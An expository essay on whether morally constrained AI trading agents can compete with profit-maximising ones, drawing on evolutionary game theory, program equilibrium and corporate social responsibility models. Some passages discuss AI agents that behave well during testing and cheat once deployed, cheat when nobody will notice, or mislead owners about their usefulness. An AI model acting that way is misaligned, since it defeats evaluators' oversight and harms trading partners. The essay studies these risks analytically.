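A firm's owners can benefit from its morals without sharing them. Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, model shareholders who care only about the firm's value but still commit it to a mission that goes beyond value. Competing or complementary firms change their behaviour in response, which leaves the shareholders better off. Frank and Pettit (2018), in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, are more cautious about how much the desire for a good reputation will improve the behaviour of commercial firms,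 which they say "leaves much to be desired". One of their remedies is for firms to publish their internal deliberations after a delay. Software might be able to disclose its deliberations in a similar way before a deal.

### When like meets like

Moral agents can also do well when they cannot see each other's preferences, provided that they mostly deal with each other. Ao and Wu report that research on how preferences evolve commonly finds that selection weakly favours those who maximise their own material payoff when partners meet at random and preferences are hidden. *Homo Moralis*, by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), kept preferences hidden but let similar types meet more often than they would by chance.

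In one model, an agent mixes self-interest with the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. It gives weight 1 − k to what it will actually earn and weight k to what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. At k = 0 it is a pure profit-maximiser, and at k = 1 it considers only the Kantian question. Against a cooperator in the standard game, cooperating scores 3 whatever k is, and cheating scores 5(1 − k) + 1k, or 5 − 4k. The agent therefore cooperates if k is at least one half.

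Suppose that a rare newcomer meets its own type with probability s and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A newcomer that cheats in a population of cooperators then earns 5(1 − s) + 1s, or 5 − 4s, on average. If s is more than one half, this is less than the 3 that cooperators earn.

The two expressions are the same, which explains Alger and Weibull's general result that the type able to resist newcomers is the one whose degree of morality, k, equals the degree of sorting, s. Asking "what if my partner did the same?" is profitable to the extent that partners do the same. An agent can therefore be too moral to compete in its market. If s is only 0.3, a cheat entering a population of unconditional cooperators earns 3.8 while they earn 3.

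Sorting among AI agents could come from a platform that admits only agents of a certain kind. A large market share would not be enough to produce sorting if agents meet at random. If one model runs 60 per cent of all agents, its copies often meet each other, but its rivals meet those copies just as often and can benefit from them in the same way.

### Programs that read each other

Frank's cooperators had to infer character from faces, but software could make it possible to inspect an agent directly. Ao and Wu's model shows how much can be lost without such inspection.

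Suppose the people in their model who value mutual cooperation for its own sake get a bonus of 3 from it. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to them and cheating a cooperator only 5, so they want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate back. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other side will do. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. With these payoffs, such a person cooperates only if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If just 30 per cent of people have this taste and nobody can tell who they are, everyone cheats and gets 1. An AI that visibly cannot cheat removes the doubt about whether it will cooperate.

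Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that inspection can produce cooperation even between owners who care only about money and will never meet again. It works like this in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma:

1. Each owner writes a program to play the game and cannot change it afterwards.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program before it chooses.
3. One possible program cooperates if the other text is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise.
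4. If both owners submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 3.

An owner who submits anything else will face a program that cheats, and can get at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is stable. Cheating is still the better move against any fixed choice by the other side, but the other side's choice now depends on the program it reads.

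Two programs that always cheat are also a stable pair, so the owners still have to settle on the cooperative pair. Cooperation also need not be fair. According to Ao and Wu, such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the standard game, this includes deals in which one side averages 4 and the other 1.5.

The obvious weakness is that the programs' text must be identical. An extra space or a different variable name makes two programs that would both have cooperated cheat each other. Later researchers replaced the comparison with simulation. In a simple version by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it runs the other program against itself and copies what that program does. When two of these meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Each level has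 a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 levels on average. It always ends in cooperation, which each level then copies. Against this program, one that always cheats gets 5 in one case out of 20 and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much worse than a cooperator gets.

Programs of this kind respond to what the other program does, so the wording of its code no longer matters. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extended the method to more than two players and to a wider range of outcomes. They also found that simulation can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, but only if the players share a source of random numbers.

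### Agents that nobody can read

An agent built on a language model also has source code, but the code mostly multiplies numbers. The agent's behaviour depends on billions of learned weights, and someone who reads them will not find a line that makes it cooperate or cheat. The results on program equilibrium therefore apply only partly to such agents.

Matching carries over most directly. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes, can show that two agents use the same weights. But agents with the same weights can behave differently under different instructions, so the fingerprint would also have to cover the instructions, memory and tools. In Anthropic's staff market, each agent worked from a different employee's wishes, so a full comparison would probably never have found a match. Owners also have good reason to hide some instructions, such as the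 lowest price they will accept. And the other side needs proof that the files it was shown are the ones running.

An owner could also let others simulate the agent, by handing over a copy or allowing them to test it. But testing a network gives only samples of its behaviour. If the agent completes 300 independent trial deals without cheating, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it cheats in fewer than 1 per cent of such deals. Lowering that limit to one deal in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. The result applies only to deals like those in the test, and the most tempting opportunities may be unusual. The agent must also be unable to tell a trial from a real deal. Simulated programs in the theoretical models cannot tell the difference, but a capable agent might, and a profit-maximiser would then behave well in the test and cheat afterwards.

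Software has a large advantage over people here because one test of a model, unlike a character reference, can cover every copy of it, as long as owners cannot alter their copies. An independent tester could spread the cost of that test over millions of deals. In Frank's model, cheaper checks lead to more cooperators, so good certification could support a larger share of moral agents than human markets do.

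Such certificates are not yet standard. Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents. It requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements, but the card does not certify how the agent will behave. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that users of their models cannot override. Published rules show what the developer intends, which is weaker evidence of how an agent behaves than testing the agent.

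The model also covers imperfect inspection. If partners can see which AI they are facing only some of the time, the commitment benefits its owner less, and people stop choosing moral AI at a point where they would have kept it under full visibility. Occasional failures of the constraint itself make moral AI more attractive, as long as they are rare enough that partners still cooperate, because the owner keeps the benefit of being trusted and sometimes regains the option to cheat. Owners may therefore prefer a constraint that rarely fails to one that never does, and such rare failures take tens of thousands of trials to find.

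Traders can avoid some of these problems by putting the constraint outside the network. An escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive, can run on ordinary code that both sides can read. Similarly, a payment service could collect the money from each buyer and report every price to the restaurant owner. She could then safely use the profit-maximising reseller too, and the moral one would lose its advantage. The moral agent's advantage is largest where no outside mechanism can check what happened, as with honest advice or care over a hidden defect. A tester would also find it hardest to confirm that the agent is moral in those deals.

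## The view that unconstrained agents win by being moral only when it pays

An agent that cheats only when cheating is profitable keeps most of the benefits of honesty. It refunds regular customers, tells the truth when a lie would be discovered, and keeps promises that others can check. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that if an unconstrained agent can copy every profitable good act and skip the rest, competition should favour it over an agent that has to perform them all.

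According to Hendrycks, natural selection can happen outside biology whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions because developers build agents with different rules, base new versions on old ones, and imitate whatever sells. The rules already differ in strictness. Ao and Wu note that Google lets developers adjust how strictly its Gemini models filter harassment or hate speech but always blocks certain core harms, while xAI's policy puts more weight on user control.

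Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent may obey the law almost all the time, but it does better on the few occasions when breaking the law is profitable and nobody will notice.

An unconstrained agent could win with only a small advantage. Suppose two resellers each receive 100 valid refund claims of $40 in a year. Eighty come from regulars who would leave if refused, and 20 from customers who are moving away or would believe a false excuse. The moral reseller pays every claim, for a total of $4,000, while the unconstrained one pays only the regulars, for a total of $3,200. If savings like this let the unconstrained agent's deployments grow 2 per cent a month faster, its share of the two agents' combined market would rise from half to about 77 per cent in five years.

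Hendrycks measures success by how widely an agent spreads, so "losing" in his argument mainly means losing deployments. Profit helps an agent spread, but so does persuading its owner that it is more useful than it is. He calls agents that spread in this way selfish, referring to their behaviour rather than their intentions.

Hendrycks's reasoning about options is sound for an agent acting alone, since an extra option can always be ignored, but it is less secure in trade. The restaurant owner sold her equipment to the scrap dealer because the reseller *could* cheat her, so having that option cost the reseller a $1,000 commission. Hendrycks discusses reputation and reciprocity, but mostly to ask whether AIs would keep cooperating with humans who had little left to offer them. He treats a conscience as something people would have to build into AI against the pressure of competition, whereas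 Frank claimed that a visible conscience could pay for itself.

### Honour as a shortcut

People often keep a promise after the other side has delivered and has nothing more to give. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people do this because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than honesty that applies only when reputation is at stake. This dislike sometimes leads people to keep promises that only harm them, and a few have chosen death over dishonour, even though dying prevented them from having more children.

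The two authors compare honour with curiosity. A capable AI will look for information when it is useful, but it does not need to enjoy murder mysteries. Similarly, it can protect its reputation when that is useful without being averse to lying. Evolution took a shortcut by making people value information and honesty for their own sake, and the authors doubt that training would happen to produce the same one.

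Human honour also has limits. Keeping deals with strangers is not universal across known cultures. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, in game-theoretic terms, the Europeans believed they were playing the last round.

Their main concern is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people and they still act that way. This is a substantial concession about ordinary trade, because an agent selling kitchen equipment does not have to be superintelligent, and a developer who wants it to be honest can train and test for honesty instead of waiting for it to appear by accident. It is unclear whether such honesty would last as agents become more capable.

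A shortcut can also be worth having because it saves effort. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that working out a separate rule for each new kind of interaction may be so demanding that evolution favours agents with one consistent set of preferences, which can include concern for others. In the refund example, the unconstrained reseller saves $800 on 100 claims, or $8 a claim. If it costs more than $8 per claim to work out whether a customer is leaving or gullible, the reseller would do better to pay every valid claim. This advantage will probably shrink as computing gets cheaper.

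### Acts or dispositions

The case for the unconstrained agent depends on its partners responding to what an agent does rather than what it is disposed to do. If they do, two agents with the same record get the same offers. The unconstrained agent can then accept every deal the moral one accepts, and cheat in those where nobody will find out.

Economists have studied this premise with models of how preferences evolve. In these models, people act on their preferences, which may include a taste for fairness or honesty, but the preferences that bring the highest material payoff are the ones that spread. Samuelson (2004) wrote in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics* that if partners treat everyone alike, the highest payoff must go to whoever chooses the most profitable actions, and "there is then no scope for anything other than material preferences".

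In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cheats do better than cooperators if nobody can tell them apart. If 40 per cent of traders always cooperate and the rest always cheat, a cooperator earns 3 when it meets another cooperator and nothing when it meets a cheat, an average of 1.2. A cheat earns 5 when it meets a cooperator and 1 when it meets another cheat, an average of 2.6. Cheats stay ahead whatever the proportions, by about 1 when cooperators are very rare and by almost 2 when nearly everyone cooperates.

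Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved in *Evolution of Preferences* that when people meet at random to play a two-person game and can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this means that both cooperate. If the players cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing only their own action. The only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma is for both to cheat.

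This strongly supports Hendrycks's view where strangers meet once and cannot judge each other. Repeated dealing can sustain honesty in other trade, but a far-sighted profit-maximiser is honest there too.

Samuelson was sceptical of the result for visible preferences, which seems to give the moral agent a chance, because agents could gain by imitating the visible signs of a valuable preference without having it. If honest resellers had a recognisable way of talking, a reseller that learned to talk like them could win the restaurant owner's business and then under-report her sales. Samuelson concluded that a proper model must let the signals evolve along with the preferences, and that "all bets are off" once they do. Arthur Robson and Samuelson extended this argument in a 2011 survey. As Ao and Wu summarise it, a successful signal attracts mimics until it is no longer very informative, and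 traders may then adopt a new signal, which attracts new mimics.

A language model can learn an honest tone from the same texts as everyone else, so tone is poor evidence of honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it does not. The salesman knows which, says it works, and asks for $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is at least 80 per cent, and the salesman's assurance does not raise that chance if a dishonest salesman would give it too. A clever salesman might sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else, which would give him an excellent record with the people who are able to judge him.

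Some signals are harder to imitate. Ao and Wu cite a model by Ed Hopkins in which altruistic behaviour is itself the signal, and altruists recover what they give up by attracting better partners. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for agents that can read and understand each other's minds. With colleagues at their research institute, they designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

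They then defined PrudentBot, which also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but defects against some that would cooperate regardless. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, it can earn 3 points against another PrudentBot and 5 against a program that cooperates with everyone. So even when agents can fully read each other's minds, one whose cooperation depends on its partner's can earn more than one that cooperates unconditionally.

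### An AI that can only cooperate

In Ao and Wu's model, traders see which AI their partner uses, and a selfish person can choose the moral AI only by giving up the option to cheat. This gives the moral agent an advantage that mimicry would normally take away. The moral AI still ends up without users, though for a different reason from the one Hendrycks gives.

People in the model meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Some are selfish and care only about money. The others are conditional cooperators. They get a bonus b from mutual cooperation, large enough that R + b is greater than T, so they cooperate when their partner is likely enough to do the same. Ao and Wu base this type on experiments in which many people behaved this way, but the experiments do not show what form the bonus takes.

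Nobody can see who is selfish. Each person chooses either the moral AI or the unconstrained one. Each then sees which AI the other chose, and they play.

Two cutoffs determine what happens. Both are shares of conditional cooperators in the population, and the numbers are for b = 3.

| Cutoff | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (P − S)/(R + b − S) | 1/6 | At or below this share, nobody chooses the moral AI |
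| (P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S) | 1/2 | Below this share, nobody cooperates unless a moral AI is available |

If conditional cooperators are 40 per cent of the population, they all cheat when there is no AI, because a partner is too likely to be selfish. Everyone earns 1. Once the moral AI becomes available, a conditional cooperator who is thinking of switching to it has to consider three kinds of partner:

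- A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI would have cheated out of caution but will now cooperate. The switch turns 1 into 6 (3 in money and 3 in bonus), a gain of 5.
- A selfish partner will cheat in any case. The switch turns 1 into 0, a loss of 1.
- A partner who already uses the moral AI makes no difference, since the two would have cooperated anyway.

When nobody has switched yet, the expected gain is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, so people start to switch. Each switch leaves fewer cautious cooperators to reassure. After 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators have switched, the cautious ones are only 12 per cent of the population, and the expected gain of 0.12 × 5 equals the expected loss of 0.6 × 1. Adoption stops there. (The lower cutoff comes from the same comparison. With a share x of conditional cooperators, the first switch is worthwhile only if 5x is more than 1 − x,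 or x is more than 1/6.)

| | Share of population | Average money | Average including the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 28 per cent | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI | 12 per cent | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Selfish people with an unconstrained AI | 60 per cent | 2.12 | 2.12 |

Everyone ends up with more than the 1 they had before. Conditional cooperators as a group earn about 1.31 in money. Selfish people gain most, because in 28 per cent of their meetings they face an AI that cannot cheat them back. They don't want to adopt the AI themselves, because that would cut their earnings from 2.12 to 1.20.

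Ao and Wu then let preferences change slowly, so that the type that earns more money becomes more common. The bonus does not count towards earnings because it is satisfaction, not income. Since selfish people earn more, the share of conditional cooperators falls, and demand for the moral AI falls with it.

| Share of conditional cooperators | Share of population using the moral AI | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish people earn |
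|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 28 per cent | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30 per cent | 16 per cent | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1/6 | None | 1 | 1 |

Near the end, conditional cooperators earn slightly less than they would have without any AI. Their share stops falling at one-sixth, when nobody uses the moral AI and everyone cheats again. Without the moral AI, everyone would have kept cheating and earning 1, and their share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

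The moral AI, which Ao and Wu call "self-liquidating", therefore loses its market even though it helps the people who choose it. Hendrycks argues that a constraint is a handicap from the start, whereas in this model people want the constraint, but selfish people make more money from it than the AI's users do.

How soon this would matter depends on how fast preferences change. Ao and Wu give no estimate and assume only that preferences change more slowly than people's choice of AI. If preferences take generations to change, a company selling moral AI could have customers for decades. The mix of preferences might shift faster among firms, since profitable ones can expand quickly. But a firm's owners would count as conditional cooperators only if they valued mutual cooperation at more than 2 on top of the 3 it earned them. Owners who care only about money never choose the moral AI in this version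 of the model.

### Visibility, loopholes and the right to refuse

A trader may not know which AI it is facing. Ao and Wu cite studies that found persistent, distinctive styles in different models' output, so a partner could sometimes guess. If each person recognises the other's AI only half the time, the lower cutoff doubles from one-sixth to one-third. When 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, only a third of them adopt the moral AI, compared with 70 per cent when the other's AI is always recognised. But selection against the moral AI's users also stops sooner, at one-third, so more conditional cooperators remain in the end.

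Loopholes have the opposite effect. If the constraint fails one time in ten, adoption at a 40 per cent share rises to about 83 per cent of conditional cooperators. The lower cutoff falls only slightly, from 16.7 to 15.5 per cent, so selection continues slightly longer. With these payoffs, partners' ability to recognise the moral AI matters much more than whether its constraint is perfect.

So far everyone has had to deal with whomever they met, but letting people refuse can change the result completely. In another version, each person sees the other's AI and can decline the deal, in which case both get a fixed amount, say 2, as in the game with an exit. In the stable outcome where everybody uses the moral AI and declines anyone who does not, each person earns 3, and someone with an unconstrained AI would get only 2. Selfish people then earn no more than conditional cooperators, so selection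 against the cooperators stops.

This good outcome is possible at any share of conditional cooperators, but it is not the only one. If 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, there is another outcome in which a quarter of them use the moral AI and accept everyone, hoping to meet another cooperator. People with unconstrained AIs decline each other but accept moral AIs. Selfish people then earn 2.3, while conditional cooperators average just under 1.9, which is less money than they would get by refusing every deal.

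Refusing to deal with people who would cheat can also leave moral agents worse off than selfish ones when moral agents are rare. Suppose that declining a deal brings 0.5, less than mutual cheating, and that conditional cooperators are a tenth of the population. In one possible outcome, they all use the moral AI and deal only with each other. They rarely find a partner, so they average 0.75, while selfish people cheat each other and average 0.95.

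This last result depends on Ao and Wu's assumption that someone who declines a deal cannot look for another partner. An online agent often could, and a platform that admitted only moral AIs would spare its members the search. Ao and Wu prove that selfish people earn at least as much as conditional cooperators whichever outcome people reach, because a selfish person can always choose the same AI and refuse the same partners. They do not predict which outcome that would be.

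### When a moral agent can choose its partners

Ao and Wu's baseline model is a hard test for the moral AI. Partners meet at random and only once, with no record of past conduct, and the moral AI has to cooperate even with a partner that is about to cheat it. Relaxing these assumptions helps the moral AI, though not always in the expected way.

Even moderate sorting would let the moral AI's users earn as much money as selfish people, about 1.77 each. This would happen if people met someone with the same kind of AI in just under a third of their meetings and a random partner in the rest, and 70 per cent of conditional cooperators still adopted the moral AI.

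Repeated meetings and reputation would protect a moral AI only if it could at least walk away from a cheat. In the usual repeated game, a trader stays honest because its partner would otherwise start cheating too. An AI that can only cooperate cannot make this threat, so a selfish person could cheat it every day and earn 5 each time. A bad reputation would not hurt the cheat either if the moral AI had to keep trading with them anyway.

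The moral AI probably loses mainly because it is assumed to be unable to tell which partners will cooperate. A more discriminating AI would cooperate with any partner that will cooperate with it and treat the others as they treat it. If it always recognises who will cooperate, and all of the 40 per cent who are conditional cooperators use it, they earn 3 from each other and 1 from selfish people, an average of 1.8. Selfish people earn 1 from everybody, so they would do better by adopting the same AI, and if they all did, everyone would earn 3. The programs that read each other's code before playing achieve the same thing.

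*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of AI in a mixed population of humans and machines. The Samaritan AI cooperates with everyone. The Discriminatory AI recognises what a human intends to do and cooperates only with those who intend to cooperate. The humans play a single prisoner's dilemma with each partner and tend to imitate others who do well.

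With the standard payoffs, a human who meets a Samaritan gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. Samaritans therefore make cheating more tempting, and no number of them can make cooperating more profitable. A human who meets a Discriminatory AI gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by cheating. In a large, well-mixed population, cooperating becomes more profitable than cheating if Discriminatory AIs make up more than half of all players, though more than a third is enough while hardly any humans cooperate.

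Yet Booker and colleagues found that Samaritans can produce more human cooperation than Discriminatory AIs when people give little weight to payoffs in deciding whom to copy. The researchers represent this weight with a number called the intensity of selection. At an intensity of 0.1, a person who considers copying someone earning 2 less than they do will copy them 45 per cent of the time. Humans then often copy the Samaritans just because the Samaritans are present and always cooperate. At an intensity of 5, a person copies someone earning 2 less about once in 22,000 chances, and the Discriminatory AIs produce more cooperation.

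Unconditional generosity looks like a poor design for markets in which owners quickly switch to the most profitable agent, because these markets are closer to the high-intensity case. But the evidence is indirect. The number of AIs in the model is fixed, so they do not compete with each other. The main analysis also assumes that the Discriminatory AI never misjudges a human's intentions.

In the standard game, the Discriminatory AI would also earn more than the Samaritan, since it gets 1 from each cheat and the Samaritan gets nothing. Whether it still counts as moral depends on how it treats cheats. A moral agent must keep its promises, but it need not make any to a partner it expects to cheat. It can decline the deal or ask for payment first. It would break its word if it promised to deliver, took the money and then kept the goods because it had judged the buyer dishonest.

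The share of people who would exploit a cooperative AI also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States in one-shot games for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma. The American participants cooperated less with AI agents than with other people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. An unconditionally cooperative agent might therefore do tolerably well in one country and badly in another.

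In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people exchanged messages with AI agents and then played games of this kind with them. The researchers gave the agents a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as they do with other humans, so being unfailingly cooperative was not enough. The fair agents were not strictly moral, since they occasionally broke promises they had made before the game, as the human players did. The experiment does not show whether they needed to break those promises, or whether equally fair agents that promised less would have done as well.

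## Whether survival goes to the agent that maximises profit

Hendrycks and Frank disagree about whether having a conscience is profitable, but both expect competition to favour whoever earns most. Economists have debated since the 1950s whether the agent that earns most must be aiming at profit, and they have found several ways in which an agent with other aims can earn the most.

The best-known defence comes from Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Economic theory assumes that firms maximise profit, although few managers do the calculations in the textbooks. Friedman answered that they don't need to, even if they set prices by habit, imitation or chance. Firms whose choices happen to match those of a well-informed profit-maximiser prosper and can expand, while the others lose resources and need outside money to keep going. After a while, the surviving firms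 behave as if they maximised profit.

A reseller that pays refunds out of conscience passes Friedman's test wherever refunds are the profitable policy. Three years before Friedman, Armen Alchian described a similar kind of selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, but he thought a firm only had to do better than its rivals to survive, not earn as much as possible.

Later work partly supports Friedman. In *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) showed that market selection favours profit-maximising firms, but that the markets it produces in the long run do not match the standard models that assume firms maximise profit.

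### Firms that pay out too much

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm earns an uncertain amount in each period and fails when its capital runs out. Its manager decides how much to pay out and how much to keep to cover losses. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected present value of all payouts.

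Each extra dollar in the cushion protects the firm less than the one before. At some point, another dollar is worth less in the cushion than paid out now, so a profit-maximiser sets a ceiling and pays out everything above it. Because the cushion never grows past that ceiling, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. If the chance of such a run is 2 per cent a year, about 13 per cent of these firms last a century and almost none last five centuries.

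A firm that always pays out less than it earns on average can build up an ever larger cushion, so it may never fail. If average earnings are m a year, the variance of earnings is s, the yearly payout is w and the starting capital is y, then

chance of surviving for ever = 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

A hypothetical firm has $100,000 in capital and earns an average of $10,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $20,000. If it pays out $8,000 a year, its chance of lasting for ever is about 63 per cent. If it pays out $5,000 a year, the chance is about 92 per cent.

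Investors will still fund a firm that gives up some profit for caution, as long as it offers the going rate of return. If that rate is $1.20 in expected payouts for every dollar invested, and a very productive firm could deliver $1.50, its manager can spend the other 30 cents on caution. Dutta and Radner conclude that after a long time nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profit, even if new profit-maximisers keep arriving.

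This is a counterexample to Friedman, but it gives little support to the idea that moral agents would outcompete profit-maximisers, because the survivors are cautious, which doesn't make them honest or kind. And although the profit-maximisers go out of business, a firm run for maximum payouts is still the better investment on average.

The result also may not apply to software agents. Dutta and Radner found that Friedman's argument holds if the most productive firm can be copied instantly and without limit, because no investor would then settle for anything less. An AI agent is much easier to copy than a firm, although its owner's capital, licences and customers are not. An owner whose agent goes bankrupt can also start another copy the next day.

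### Two sellers, one of whom cares about customers

Aiming at profit can also lower a seller's earnings because of how its rivals respond. Suppose two sellers of identical goods each choose how many units to make, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output.

1. **Both sellers maximise profit.** A seller whose rival makes q units does best by making (12 − q)/2. Both are doing their best when each makes 4. The price is 4 and each earns 16.
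2. **One seller cares about customers.** Customers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it equals half the square of total output. Suppose the first seller counts a third of this surplus alongside its own profit, and the rival knows it. The first seller's best output is now (36 − 2q)/5, while the rival still follows the old rule. The two rules fit together when the first makes 6 and the rival makes 3. The price is 3, so the first seller earns 18 and the rival earns 9.
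3. **Both sellers care this much.** Each makes about 5.1 units, the price falls to 1.7 and each earns about 8.8.

In the second case, the seller that does not aim only at profit earns 2 more than it would have by aiming at it. This is because the rival makes less when it expects the other seller to make a lot. A profit-maximiser could announce that it would make 6 units, but once the rival had settled on 3, the profit-maximiser would earn more by making 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. The rival can foresee this, so it ignores the announcement. Concern for customers works here as a commitment, like the honesty that got the reseller the restaurant owner's equipment, but here a competitor responds to it.

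Too much concern is expensive, as the outcomes for different weights on customers' surplus show. The rival is a profit-maximiser throughout.

| Weight on customers' surplus | Concerned seller makes | Rival makes | Concerned seller earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a profit-maximiser, the concerned seller earns the most with a weight of one third. At 0.6, it earns no more than it would with a weight of zero, though still four times as much as its rival. At 1, it gives its goods away.

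The rival's owner may have the same idea. *Strategic (Corporate) Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich, 2020) includes a study with Marco Sahm in which owners who want only profit choose how much weight their firms give to social concern. Each owner has a reason to choose some concern, and with two sellers, each picks a weight of about 0.22. In the example, each then earns about 12.3, less than the 16 each would have earned if neither firm had cared.

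### Why the advantage is fragile

The concerned seller gains only if it is large enough to move the price. With ten sellers, if one made 6 units, the other nine would cut back to 0.6 units each. It would earn 3.6, compared with about 1.2 if all ten maximised profit, but it would be supplying more than half the market. A seller that could never supply more than a thousandth of the market would not cause anyone to cut back. When every owner can choose a weight, the weight they settle on also shrinks as the number of sellers grows, from 0.22 with two sellers to about 0.09 with ten, and it approaches zero as more sellers join.

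The rival must also know that the seller cares about customers. If it wrongly believes it faces a profit-maximiser, it makes 4 units. The concerned seller then makes 5.6 and earns 13.4, less than the 16 it would have earned by maximising profit. Planer-Friedrich suggests that a firm could make its concern public by writing it into its charter or by hiring a manager with known views. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor, 2008) gives the New York Times as an example of a firm incorporated to pursue goals besides maximum profit. Rivals would find an AI agent's concern for customers as hard to verify as its honesty.

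The most important condition for online trade is that sellers compete by choosing quantities. A seller will make less if it expects its rival to make more, but it will usually cut its price if it expects its rival to charge less. Suppose two sellers of similar products compete on price, and each one's sales are 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Two profit-maximisers charge $4 and earn $32 each. If one of them cares enough about customers to fix its price at $3, the other drops to $3.75, and the first seller's earnings fall to $29.25. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm found that under price competition a profit-minded owner will choose no concern for customers at all. Quantity competition suits markets where sellers commit to stock or capacity in advance. An agent that can change its prices every minute is probably closer to price competition.

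### Populations of concerned firms

Selection can spread this sort of concern even when it makes every seller worse off. Suppose many sellers meet in random pairs, each has a weight of either zero (a profit-maximiser) or one third (a concerned seller), and the type that earns more becomes more common. A seller paired with a profit-maximiser earns 18 if it is concerned and 16 if it is not, while a seller paired with a concerned seller earns 8.8 if it is concerned and 9 if it is not. The population settles at about 92 per cent concerned sellers. Both types then average 9.6, whereas each seller would have earned 16 in a population of profit-maximisers.

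*Why firms should care for customers* (Königstein and Müller, 2001) used this kind of evolutionary reasoning to show that it can also be profitable for firms to care only about their own customers. With identical goods, however, this leads to an arms race. In the two-seller example, the best weight against a profit-maximiser is one half, the best reply to one half is two thirds, and the best reply to that is three quarters. *Why Firms Should Care for All Consumers* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2016) points out that the process ends with both firms at a weight of 1 and no profit. Concern for all consumers escalates less, because a firm that has it also values the welfare of its rival's customers. The best reply to a rival with a weight of one third is then only one sixth.

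*Evolutionary competition in a mixed market with socially concerned firms* (Kopel, Lamantia and Szidarovszky, 2014) models a market in which firms can switch between pursuing only profit and pursuing a mixture of profit and consumer welfare. The socially concerned firms could have both larger market shares and higher profits, as long as they did not give consumer welfare too much weight. Their survival depended heavily on customers' willingness to pay extra for their products, and in the long run the market could contain both types of firm or only one.

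Concern may be more expensive than in these examples, for instance if a responsible firm has to use costlier materials. *The persistence of social strategies under increasing competitive pressure* (Kopel and Lamantia, 2018) finds that in this case the prospects of concerned firms first improve and then worsen as the number of firms grows.

### Spite works as well as kindness

Ten years before Dutta and Radner, Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, found another exception to Friedman's rule. A firm with market power can give up some of its own profit in a way that lowers its rivals' profits even more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

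The two sellers who each make 4 units and earn 16 illustrate this. If one raises its output to 5 and the other does not react, the price falls to 3. The first seller now earns 15 and its rival earns 12. If each needs 13 to stay in business, the rival fails. The kind seller that fixed its price at $3 also hurt its rival more than itself, though unintentionally. It lost $2.75, while its rival lost about $3.88.

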